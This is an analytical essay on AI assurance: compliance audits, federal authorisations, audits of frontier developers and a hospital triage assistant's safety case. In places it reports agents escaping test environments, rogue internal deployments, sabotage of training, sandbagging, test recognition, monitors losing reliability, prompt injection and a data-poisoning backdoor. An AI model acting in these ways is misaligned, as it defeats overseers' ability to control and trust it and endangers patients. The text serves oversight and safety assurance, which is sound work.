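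The card industry's usual reply to such cases is that the company was not compliant when the breach happened. Visa made this argument in 2009 after a breach at Heartland, a payment processor that had also passed an assessment. Target later told investors that the card networks' forensic investigator had concluded the same about it, although an independent assessor had found its payment network compliant only that autumn.

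Verizon, which assesses companies and investigates breaches, reported in 2015 that none of the breached companies it had investigated in ten years had been fully compliant when they were breached. It also found that only 29% of companies were still fully compliant less than a year after passing. At that rate, roughly seven in ten breached companies would have been out of compliance even if compliance made no difference. Verizon found all of them out of compliance, which is some evidence that compliance helps. But investigators who know that thieves got in will search much harder for a broken rule than an annual assessor does.

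If the industry is right, a company's pass from September tells its customers rather little about its security in November.

### The authorisation to operate

US federal agencies may not put an information system into service until a senior official has signed an authorisation to operate. The agency first works out how much harm a failure could cause, then selects security and privacy controls from a catalogue that NIST maintains and puts them in place. Assessors check whether the controls work in that system. The official reads their findings, along with a list of the remaining weaknesses and the plans to fix them, and decides whether to accept the risk on the agency's behalf. Once the system is authorised, the agency must keep monitoring it, and a significant change can require a new decision.

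This is the closest any of these schemes comes to approving a deployment. A named person is accountable for the decision, which covers one agency's use of one system with known weaknesses.

Checking every control for every system would take too long, so systems can inherit controls that assessors have already examined elsewhere. The General Services Administration runs cloud.gov, a platform on which other agencies can build applications. At one time, a moderate-impact system on cloud.gov needed 325 controls. The cloud.gov team handled 269 of them (83%), shared 41 with the agency and left 15 to it. The agency's assessors could therefore accept the existing evidence for the 269, such as those for locked data centres and for patching the platform's servers, and concentrate on the other 56.

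If the hospital in the example belonged to the Department of Veterans Affairs, its assistant could inherit controls in this way from the company that hosts the model. The hospital would still have to show who can log in, what the assistant may do with patients' records, and how staff would detect a break-in. These controls mostly cover security and privacy, so a fully authorised assistant could still mark a message about a swollen calf as routine, unless the hospital also tested for that and showed the official the result.

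The process is slow and expensive. 18F, a technology team in the General Services Administration, wrote in 2018 that it had cut the time for its own authorisations from more than six months to about 30 days, partly by focusing on one system at a time. Cloud companies that want many agencies to reuse one assessment go through a programme called FedRAMP. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that agencies and companies estimated the cost at anywhere from tens of thousands to millions of dollars. The General Services Administration said in 2025 that the wait for FedRAMP's final review, once more than a year, had fallen to about five weeks.

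Inheritance also spreads weaknesses. In November 2014 the inspector general of the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps records on federal employees, reported that 11 of the 21 systems due for authorisation that year were running without a valid one. Two of the 11 were support systems that hosted more than 65% of the systems the agency ran itself, so a weakness in either could affect most of those systems. The inspector general recommended that the agency consider shutting down the unauthorised systems, but it kept them running. The following year the agency disclosed that intruders had taken the background investigation records of 21.5 million people, though signed authorisations might not have kept them out.

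## Risks that only an assessment of the whole organisation can show

If a thief copied the hospital's model from the developer's computers, the assistant would go on sorting messages as before, and no test at the hospital could reveal the theft. Somebody has to examine the developer to learn how well it guards its models, what it does with unreleased ones, and who can overrule its safety staff.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, make the most detailed case for assessing the whole organisation. They want independent experts with access to confidential information to check the safety claims and practices of the companies that build the most capable AI. They consider the whole company the most important level of analysis, and think auditors should look at its models, computing hardware and governance together. The paper's 48 authors do not all endorse every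 claim in it. Brundage's institute, AVERI, promotes such audits, though he says in *The Launch of AVERI* that it plans only some pilots and does not aim to become the auditor.

### Four ways to misjudge a company

An auditor can assess one system correctly and still be wrong about the company that made it. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four versions of it.

One of these risks has been called portfolio blindness. A developer runs many models at once, including research models, previews for partners, versions adapted for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than any public product. An auditor who examines only the flagship product may correctly find it well controlled but miss a more dangerous system elsewhere in the company.

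Auditors who test a copy of the product make a similar mistake if they ignore configuration drift and assume that customers get the same thing. The developer may have relaxed a filter since the test, or may send some users' requests to a different model at certain times of day.

A company's models can also be more dangerous together than they are separately. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer with two models. One is a highly capable autonomous agent that has learned no secret information about biological weapons, and the other is much weaker but has learned some dangerous unpublished data. Separate tests might find little wrong with either model, but together they could do serious harm. Auditors can also overestimate the risk, because strong controls may make a model with worrying abilities fairly safe to use.

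A developer may protect its public service with secure logins, usage limits and monitoring, but leave its model weights poorly guarded. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two leading AI companies.

### The AI Assurance Levels

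Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels so that readers of an audit know how many such errors it could have missed. A level describes the auditor's confidence, not the company's performance, so an auditor could conclude with very high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor.

| Level | Duration | Access | What it can detect | What it cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
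| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, used from outside; some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internal workings; samples of logs; decision records; staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; broken procedures in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
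| 3, high | Several years | All models and training data; authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; inspections at short notice; several independent audit teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in cryptography |

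Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at level 1 and $1 million or more at level 2. Levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they considered level 1 achievable and expected level 2 to become practical by the middle of the year. They thought levels 3 and 4 might be ready in 2027 if large investments began soon.

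The breast implant maker PIP would probably have passed at level 1, where auditors accept most of a company's statements without checking them. At level 2 they collect their own evidence, but they still assume that their samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving them. PIP's auditors also relied on samples. Auditors would have the authority to investigate any suspicious figure as far as necessary only at level 3 and above.

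A customer would learn more from even a level 1 audit than from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. In the paper's invented examples, level 1 auditors report that three weeks of tests produced no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Level 2 auditors have repeated the company's own capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. Both findings would be useful to a hospital, but neither concerns patients' messages.

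### Harm before a model's release

Developers normally use a new model themselves before they sell it. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it in April 2026, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months. During this time, some staff may work with versions that lack the usual safeguards. The model may also have access to training systems, security controls and the company's own code.

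Delaney and colleagues consider the risks from an AI system that misbehaves on its own initiative and from an employee who misuses or steals one. Either could sabotage the company's research, carry out an attack or take a copy of the weights. An AI system that sabotaged its successors' training would be particularly hard to deal with, because the damage could build up over generations before anyone noticed.

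Outsiders see little of how developers use their models internally. Most legal duties begin only when a developer releases a system, as Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes outside assurance as mostly narrow technical testing that leaves out the risks of internal use. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), far less is known about how companies decide to use a model internally than about how they decide to release one.

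California now requires developers to provide regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the law does not specify what the summaries must disclose. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) suggests questions for developers to answer, such as how long internal models work without a human steering them and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Full answers could help competitors or attackers, so the paper proposes publishing only summaries and giving the details to regulators and trusted outsiders.

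METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried an assessment of this kind in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided their most capable internal models and confidential information about how they used and monitored these models. METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it highly robust against security and monitoring.

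The companies could have left the project without anyone outside knowing, and they could remove confidential details from the report. METR admits that its need for good relations with them affected some of its decisions, such as how hard to argue over deletions. METR's conclusion is still valuable because nobody could have reached it by testing the companies' products at a customer's office.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) report that AI agents went beyond their test environments in 2026 and reached other computer systems. OpenAI says the main cause was a research model that it had not meant to release. An auditor who examined only OpenAI's public products would have missed that model.

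Both companies also describe weaknesses in how they worked. One OpenAI team had noticed warning signs in late May, but the leaders handling a related security problem in early July did not know how significant those signs were. At Anthropic, staff were creating training environments, the simulated tasks in which models practise, faster than the company could vet them. Reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed automated warnings about faulty environments. From April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but in that effort it overlooked the tests, especially those run by outside partners.

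Anthropic suspects that faulty training environments contributed to the incidents, but has not established this. Tests of a finished model might reveal that it cheats, but not that reviewers were falling behind or that a warning had not reached the people who needed it. A company could fix those problems before they affected its next model.

An organisation's incentives are just as hard to see from outside. Brundage and colleagues warn that commercial deadlines can lead managers to press safety staff to test less or approve a model too early. They cite surveys of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA's interests, in which 39% felt undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. By then, Boeing itself was certifying 96% of the 737 Max's parts. A company with frightened employees may still have excellent written procedures,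 so an auditor has to interview staff in confidence to find out about such pressure.

### The argument against a product safety model

In *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, published by the research group AI Impacts, Korzekwa (2023) criticises a common kind of proposal in which a company develops an AI system, tests it, and releases it if it passes. Korzekwa gives two reasons why this would fail for advanced AI.

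One risk is that unsafe AI can do substantial harm during development, before the tests used to decide whether to release it. In 2023 this was largely a prediction, and the incidents of 2026 have confirmed it. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (Chan, 2025) notes that governments require strong security from laboratories that study dangerous pathogens even before there is a finished product.

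Korzekwa's other reason is that nobody can yet reliably predict from tests how an AI system will behave in use. In one experiment, a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to hold the object. In another, evolving computer programs came to detect the test environment and stopped reproducing there, which hid how fast they reproduced elsewhere.

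This is a good reason to examine how a developer trained a model as well as its test results. But it is only a limited argument for organisational audits, because auditors also rely partly on tests, and a careful training process can still produce a model that behaves differently in use. The hospital may be better placed than the auditors to find ordinary errors, because its nurses can check how the assistant sorted last week's real messages instead of relying on artificial tests.

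Korzekwa accepts that rules like those for product safety could be useful in combination with others, and does not claim to be an expert on them. Product regulators often do more than test the finished product. The FDA, for example, inspects medical device factories, and the results can help predict recalls. The essay's criticism applies to relying on final testing alone, which few safety engineers would defend.

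### A flaw that every customer shares

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks. A failure in a bank's processes can make a safe financial product risky overnight, whereas a drug company usually cannot make a pill more dangerous after shipping it. A rented model is more like the bank's product, because the developer keeps running, updating and securing it for as long as the hospital uses it. One successful attack on a widely used model could disrupt systems throughout the economy.

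Suppose that 400 hospitals use the same model and that each has a 1% chance of a serious failure this year. If the causes are local and independent, about four hospitals will have a failure, and it is very unlikely that more than a dozen will. If the only possible cause is a flaw in the shared model, there is a 99% chance that no hospital has a failure and a 1% chance that all 400 fail together. Each hospital's risk is the same in both cases, so assessing one hospital cannot show which case applies. The difference matters greatly to a health ministry that has to find beds for the patients.

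Local tests can also miss a shared flaw. A dishonest employee could alter the training data so that the model marks any message containing a certain phrase as routine. If the phrase occurs in one message in 100,000, a trial with 2,000 messages has a 2% chance of including it. Ball and Ramakrishnan are therefore right that a model's users can do little about some of its most worrying properties. Auditors at the developer might not find the altered data either, but they could check who could change the training data and whether anyone reviewed the changes.

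### What follows for one deployment

These arguments show that some evidence has to come from the developer. A customer's tests cannot reveal theft, secret training runs, internal use or pressure on staff, because these are facts about the company. Some of them matter to the hospital's own patients, because sabotage during training could affect every assistant built on the model. Brundage and colleagues say that an audit of a company building on a frontier model would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the underlying model or system.

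None of the arguments shows that a good report on the developer would be enough for the hospital, and two of the four abstraction errors suggest that it would not be. If safe parts can form an unsafe whole inside the developer, they can do so again when the hospital adds its record search, its instructions and its nurses. An auditor who treated a finding about the developer as a finding about the assistant would make the same kind of mistake that Brundage and colleagues warn against, because the developer is only one part of the deployment.

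They focus on "upstream" audits because improving a model benefits the many applications built on it, and they leave out companies that only deploy other companies' systems. They expect that managing the risks well will also require assessing particular deployments in high-risk settings.

Their proposal for handling configuration drift supports the same point. An audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, so they want auditors to monitor fast-changing parts of a system continuously and automatically, and to review major events such as a new release. Auditors would thoroughly assess slower-changing matters, such as governance and safety culture, once or twice a year. Each certificate would list the model version, safety settings and route of deployment it depends on, and would lapse or drop to a lower grade if these changed materially. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, by contrast,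 does not lapse when the developer changes models. The proposed monitoring would still cover only the developer's systems, so it would not detect a change to the hospital's own instructions.

These proposals also leave out much of what worries the hospital. Delaney and colleagues exclude errors that a model makes only because a task is too hard for it. Brundage and colleagues include unintended behaviour, such as giving false medical information, but concentrate on failures that could plausibly cause large-scale harm. A delay until Monday in assessing one patient's swollen calf would be minor by that standard.

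### Where scarce auditors should work

People who want to assess companies and people who want to assess deployments agree more than one might expect. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who also co-wrote the auditing paper, say there is "no such thing as a safe model per se". Much like Narayanan and Kapoor, they see safety mainly as a property of the systems and processes around a model.

They also predict that the most widely used systems will mostly belong to the leading developers, or to organisations acting for them. Where this is true, an audit of the company can also cover the deployment. OpenAI, for example, writes ChatGPT's default instructions, chooses its filters and knows when it changes them. The prediction does not hold for the hospital, which built its own assistant, or for any other customer that connects a rented model to its own records and staff.

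People also disagree, more basically, about which risks deserve attention first. Those who fear model theft, a biological attack or AI agents that escape human control will want the best auditors inside the few companies where these could originate. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten such companies in the United States, and point out that few regulators have the necessary expertise. They also worry that regulating every use would be burdensome, and argue that under one Texas bill a small business might have had to write a risk management plan before advertising a job on social media. That is a reasonable objection to a badly drafted law, but it does not show that examining a hospital's AI assistant would be useless to the hospital.

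People who worry mainly about everyday failures, such as missed diagnoses and wrongly refused benefits, will want more of the assessment effort to go to individual deployments. Each of these failures is small, but they could add up across thousands of deployments, and nobody yet has good figures to compare their total harm with the chance of a catastrophe.

If 400 hospitals split the cost of a $1 million level 2 audit, each would pay $2,500, and all of them could use the same report. If each hospital spent that $2,500 on examining its own system instead, it would get a few days of an expert's time. That is too short for a thorough study but might be enough to discover that the record search leaves out recent operations. The two kinds of work also require different people. Finding a hidden training run takes specialists in computing hardware and model internals, whereas a nurse who has spent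 years answering patients' messages may be the best person to judge whether the assistant has sorted a message wrongly.

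## What evidence about one deployment would contain

A hospital can show that its own assistant is safe enough by writing a safety case, which contains claims, evidence, and the arguments that connect them. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date the method's formal introduction to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. Engineers have since written safety cases for military aircraft, offshore oil installations and tall buildings. For the hospital, the main claim might be that the assistant seldom marks an urgent message as routine. The evidence would include a test on local messages, and the argument would explain why the results should also hold for next month's messages.

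AI developers have taken up the idea. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI models as for aviation or nuclear power. The hospital's task is easier in one respect, because its assistant does one job and experienced nurses can usually tell whether it did that job correctly.

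Feakins and colleagues think that most safety cases for frontier AI start too late. The developer tests a finished model, finds nothing seriously wrong, and argues that it is therefore safe to release. Aircraft engine makers also test their products, but they rely as much on the decisions they made throughout the design. Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", when people write a safety case to justify a decision they have already made. Some AI safety researchers object to safety cases altogether because they think safety cases distort people's thinking and developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. That objection is fair for a document written in the week before launch, but it applies less to one that the hospital starts before it builds the assistant and keeps correcting until it switches the assistant off.

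### The claim and its limits

Even a careful developer can leave a claim vague. Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues spent about four person-months examining it and reported their findings in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument, but they could not tell what counted as severe harm, or whether the "model" included its tools, memory and filters. "Internal deployment" might have meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It was also unclear to them how long the conclusion was supposed to hold, or whether anyone had used it to make a decision. The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind, so the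 company may have some of the answers.

The hospital could avoid most of these problems with a claim like this:

> Between 1 April and 30 September 2027, configuration 14 of the message assistant will mark fewer than 1% of urgent messages from adult patients as routine.

The case would define an urgent message as one that two nurses agree needs attention within the hour, with a doctor deciding when they disagree. It would need a separate claim about dangerous advice in draft replies. It would also list exclusions, such as messages about children, and state the decision it supports, which is whether to let nurses leave routine messages until the next working day.

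Testing can't tell the hospital whether a 1% miss rate is acceptable, and that choice affects patients' lives. If the hospital receives 300 messages a day and 2% are urgent, a 1% miss rate means about 22 urgent messages a year are delayed too long. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West complain that AI companies have borrowed the term "safety case" while leaving open how safe is safe enough. They argue that engineers should measure a risk and that society, through its institutions, should decide how much of it to accept. They write mainly about military AI, but patients also have an interest in who sets the acceptable miss rate.

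The hospital may want to compare the assistant with how it handled messages before. Staff typically answer patients' messages in the order they arrive, according to *Large language model triaging of simulated nephrology patient inbox messages*. An urgent message could then wait behind fifty prescription requests, so an assistant that catches 99 urgent messages in 100 could be a great improvement. Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a threshold for safety-critical AI because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. That is a good reason to check which messages the assistant misses as well as how many, but the hospital should still make the comparison.

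British safety regulation also requires whoever is responsible for a risk to make it "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. By that standard, the hospital would still have to add the fixed rule for recent surgical patients even if it met the 1% target, because the rule costs very little.

### The record of the configuration

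"Configuration 14" needs a written record detailed enough to rebuild the assistant. The record covers the nine items that make up the deployment, with the full text of the instructions and a digital fingerprint of every file. Every test result in the safety case then includes the number of the configuration that produced it.

The safety case has to rest partly on the assumption that the developer serves the model version named in the contract. An auditor's finding that the developer keeps reliable records of which versions it serves would support this assumption. A management system certificate supports it more weakly, unless the hospital can see that the auditors checked those records.

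### Hazards in the hospital's own workflow

Safety engineers distinguish a hazard, which is a possible source of harm, from a hazardous event, in which the hazard can cause harm. They record both in a hazard log, along with the action that deals with each. To fill in the log, the hospital's team could follow messages from the patient's phone to the nurse's reply and ask at every step what could go wrong. The entries below are invented.

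| Hazardous event | Control | Evidence that the control works |
|---|---|---|
| A patient sends a photograph of an infected wound, which the assistant cannot read | Software sends every message with an attachment to a nurse | A test with each type of file |
| A mother writes about her baby from her own account | The assistant marks any message about a child as urgent | A test with messages that never state the child's age |
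| The connection to the developer fails on a Saturday | After ten minutes, unsorted messages go to the nurse on duty | A rehearsal in which the team cuts the connection |
| A calm, well-written draft persuades a nurse that a message is harmless | The nurse reads the message before the draft appears | A test with drafts that contain deliberate errors |

The second control may be weaker than it looks. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a test in which GPT-4 had to detect messages written on behalf of patients aged 12 to 17. It detected 76% of them. Newer models probably do better, but the hospital would need to check.

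A team that starts from one theory of how AI goes wrong will leave ordinary failures out of the log. DeepMind argued from the assumption that a model would need both great stealth and an awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm. Barrett and colleagues replied by citing the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, when a faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without anyone hiding anything. The example shows that a single bad change that gets through ordinary checks can cause severe harm, though it does not refute DeepMind's whole argument, which was about misaligned AI.

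The best control removes the hazard. If the assistant has no permission to send replies or delete messages, the hospital does not need to estimate how often it would do so wrongly.

### How many messages a test needs

Suppose the assistant misses a share *p* of urgent messages. If each message is a separate random draw, the chance that it sorts *n* urgent messages correctly in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) uses the same binomial model for software that receives a long series of inputs.

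If the miss rate *p* is 1%, the chance of 300 correct answers in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. A hospital that sees no misses in 300 urgent messages can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%. For *n* messages with no misses, the bound is the value of *p* that solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. This is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

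But the assistant has to identify urgent messages among all the others. If 2% of messages are urgent, the hospital needs about 15,000 messages to obtain 300 urgent ones, which takes 50 days at 300 messages a day. Someone also has to read them all to find out which were urgent. *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages* reports that primary care doctors typically spend an hour and a half a day on about 150 inbox messages. At that speed, one person would need 150 hours to read all 15,000.

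A single miss makes a considerable difference.

| Misses observed | 95% upper bound after 300 urgent messages | Urgent messages needed to support "below 1%" | Total messages, if 2% are urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 299 | 15,000 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 473 | 24,000 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 628 | 31,000 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 773 | 39,000 |

The hospital should choose a row before it starts. If it extends the test each time the result disappoints, it gives a bad assistant several chances to pass, and the 95% confidence level no longer holds. The top row needs the fewest messages but is also the most likely to fail a good assistant. An assistant with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half what the claim allows, has only a 22% chance of handling 300 urgent messages without a miss.

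If the software team adds a line to the instructions after a miss, it can't safely keep the other 299 results. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that an attempted repair can introduce a new fault, and the only way they see to gain confidence in the repair is to run the corrected software for a long time without a failure. The hospital now has configuration 15, so the count starts again. Running the old 300 messages through it takes a few minutes and may expose a new fault. But the team wrote the new line with one of those messages in mind, so a perfect score on them is weaker evidence than a perfect score on new ones.

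The 3/*n* rule also fails if the messages are not representative or not independent. *Using large language model to guide patients* cites a review of 5 million messages in which about 30% of threads contained three or more messages. Four messages from one patient about the same chest pain are closer to one test than four, so the hospital should count one urgent message per patient. If its 300 urgent messages come from 200 patients, the bound rises to 1.5%.

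Published tests seldom meet these conditions, usually because they had other aims. *Use of a Medical Communication Framework to Assess the Quality* (Lee, Richards and colleagues, 2025) examined 201 AI-written replies to real messages from primary care patients, which the researchers had picked for variety. Picking varied messages helps reveal what kinds of mistake occur, but it cannot show how often mistakes occur in replies to ordinary messages. The nephrology study found near-perfect agreement in ChatGPT's sorting decisions, but the researchers had made up the messages, and patients' own messages are often vaguer.

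An overall rate can also hide the hazard the hospital fears most. Perhaps only ten of the 300 urgent messages come from patients with signs of a blood clot after surgery. Even if the assistant catches all ten, the upper bound on its miss rate for blood clots is 26%. The team should write another 100 to 200 such messages, varying where the important symptom appears and how it is worded. Invented messages can't be used to estimate a rate either, but they can show whether the assistant tends to overlook the last line, for example.

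### A trial in which nobody relies on the assistant

*A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI*, a tutorial on testing message tools, recommends testing first in an isolated copy of the system, because an unfinished tool can damage live records. Once the assistant works there, the hospital can run the silent trial described earlier, in which the nurses do not see its output.

In a further stage, the nurses see the assistant's output but still do not depend on it. A nurse reads a message and records whether it is urgent before the assistant's mark and draft appear on the screen. This order matters because a nurse who sees "routine" first may read the message less carefully and accept that mark. If the nurse and the assistant disagree, a second nurse looks at the message. This stage also lets nurses report problems that comparing labels would not reveal, such as drafts too long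 to check properly.

Nurses also make mistakes, and if a nurse and the assistant both overlook the swollen calf, the trial counts the message as correctly sorted. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, raise the same doubt about software tests in general, because their results depend on whatever judges the answers. The hospital can reduce the problem by checking which patients came to its emergency department within a week of sending a message that the nurse and the assistant had both called routine.

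### Whether the nurses catch errors

The hospital cannot claim that nurses will correct bad drafts unless it has measured how often they do. It could mix 100 drafts with dangerous errors planted in them into a practice queue of 1,000 that is not connected to real patients. If the nurses catch 80 of them, their true catch rate is probably between 71% and 87%.

That would be less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose one draft in 50 contains a dangerous error and nurses miss one error in five. At 300 messages a day, an average of more than one dangerous reply would reach patients daily. The real figure could be higher or lower, because errors in real drafts may be harder or easier to spot than the planted ones.

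*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in live trials clinicians needed to edit nearly all AI-written drafts before sending them, so at least at first, staff do not simply press "send". But researchers commonly measured how much of the text clinicians changed, which does not show whether they caught the errors. A nurse can rewrite three sentences for tone and leave the wrong dose in the fourth. Barrett and colleagues list common reasons human oversight fails, including time pressure, fatigue from too many alerts, and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer over one's own judgement. These problems get worse with time, so the hospital should repeat the test after six months, preferably at the end of a shift.

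This check protects patients only from bad drafts, not from a delay after the assistant wrongly marks a message as routine.

### Where the case has to rely on the developer

Barrett and colleagues argue that product tests can never justify a high-stakes deployment on their own, and that aviation, nuclear power and medical devices also require evidence about the organisation. The hospital's local tests leave several gaps that call for evidence about the developer. Whenever the safety case cites the developer, it should identify the document, the model version, the date and who checked the finding, and state which assumption the finding supports.

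Testing cannot rule out very rare disasters. To support a claim that a flaw affects no more than one message in a million, the hospital would need 3 million messages without a failure, which would take 27 years. Butler and Finelli considered aircraft computers that are allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, engineers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

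Littlewood and Strigini show that a good track record helps less than people expect. Suppose that a developer's process has produced 20 models without a disaster, and that we know nothing else about it. Their formula, (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of disaster-free models so far, gives an expected chance of 21/22, or about 95%, that the next model will also be free of disaster. That would be unacceptably low for an aircraft flight. Combining a successful process with a long, failure-free test gives more confidence than either alone, as in the earlier example with Bayes' rule, but they found that the improvement is not dramatic.

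In 2011 they denied having set any fixed limit to what testing can show. Faster computers had made long simulated tests practical, so the main doubt was now whether the tests themselves were sound. Similarly, the hospital could have another model write a million patient messages overnight, but it would then have to trust that they resemble real ones and that the scoring is correct.

For rare disasters, the hospital needs the developer's record of serious incidents across all its customers, and an outside audit of who can alter the training data and how well the developer protects its models. The safety case should cite the audit and its level of assurance to support the assumption that nobody has tampered with the model, but it should not turn the audit into a probability. The hospital can also make a disaster less harmful, for example by keeping a telephone line that works without the assistant.

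Attackers are a different problem because they choose their messages deliberately. An attacker could hide an instruction in a message telling the assistant to include another patient's test results in its draft. If one wording in ten million works, random testing will almost certainly miss it, but a determined attacker may find it in an afternoon and use it every day. The effort an attack takes is a more useful measure. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that the time the institute's experts needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. They could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested.

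The developer should supply the results of such attacks on the current version, and the safety case should report them in the same form, stating what access the testers had, how many hours they spent, and whether they succeeded. The hospital should then assume that somebody will eventually succeed. If ordinary software outside the model limits each search to the sender's own record, the assistant cannot reveal another patient's results, whatever the message tells it to do.

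A model that recognises a test may also behave better than usual, or deliberately do worse to hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. System cards from late 2026 report signs that recent models sometimes recognise tests. Barrett and colleagues criticised DeepMind's case for not ruling out sandbagging. They judged that DeepMind's tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not show the dangerous abilities on those tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked them in real use.

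The model is unlikely to recognise the hospital's silent trial as a test, because the messages come from real patients through the real system. It is more likely to recognise the invented messages. The safety case depends on the developer's tests for behaviour that the hospital cannot test at all, such as whether the model would sabotage other systems. The developer should report how often the model appeared to recognise that it was being tested, and whether it behaved differently when it did. The safety case should then state only that the model did not behave this way in these tests, without claiming that it never would.

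### Monitoring after launch

Once nurses rely on the assistant, they stop reading routine messages promptly, and the hospital loses its easiest way of finding mistakes. Random checks are a poor substitute. If the assistant misses 1% of urgent messages, about one in 4,900 messages marked routine is actually urgent, so a nurse who rereads 500 of them in a month has a 10% chance of finding one. The hospital will learn more from patients who telephone or arrive in the emergency department within three days of sending a message marked routine.

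The hospital could also have a second AI model reread the routine messages. The UK AI Security Institute has used a similar method to look for models cheating in its tests. It measured how many cases its monitor failed to catch by trying it on examples people had already identified, and it treats the monitor's count as a lower bound. The hospital should do the same. If its monitor catches 80% of the known misses and finds four in a month, the best estimate is five, or more if the unknown misses are of a kind the monitor also overlooks.

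The developer can watch for things the hospital cannot see, such as a model taking unauthorised actions for many customers at once. This monitoring relies partly on reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) expects this to become harder, because models can do more reasoning without writing it down as they get better at predicting text, and because some kinds of training give them more control over what they write. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the UK AI Security Institute's tests of new models, many of the properties monitors depend on are weakening, some faster than expected. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that the limits of many monitoring techniques are still poorly understood.

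This hardly matters for missed blood clots, because the hospital can compare the assistant's marks with what happened to the patients, but it does matter for any part of the safety case that assumes the developer would notice deliberate misbehaviour. The developer should supply its monitor's measured detection rate for the model version in use, and the hospital should stop using that figure when the version changes, even if the monitor stays the same.

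### Changes that void the conclusion

Barrett and colleagues recommend stating in advance what observations would invalidate a safety case. The hospital could choose five confirmed misses in one month. With about 180 urgent messages a month and a true miss rate of 1%, five or more misses would occur in only about 4% of months. Five misses would therefore be a strong sign that the claim is false, and nurses should go back to opening every message while the team investigates.

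Other changes void part of the case before anything goes wrong.

| Change | What no longer holds | What the hospital repeats |
|---|---|---|
| A new model version or reasoning setting | All results for sorting and drafting | The saved messages, then a new silent trial |
| An edit to the instructions, filters or record search | The results for sorting and drafting, unless the team can show that the edit does not affect them | The saved messages, then a trial whose length depends on the edit |
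| A new tool or permission | The argument that the assistant cannot send or delete anything | The hazard log, from the beginning |
| A new group of patients or a new task | The claim | Everything |
| Less time for nurses to check drafts | The measured rate at which they catch errors | The test with planted errors |
| The developer corrects or withdraws a document that the case cites | The assumption that the document supported | A review of that assumption |

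The case also expires on 30 September 2027, because patients, staff and diseases change even if nobody edits a file.

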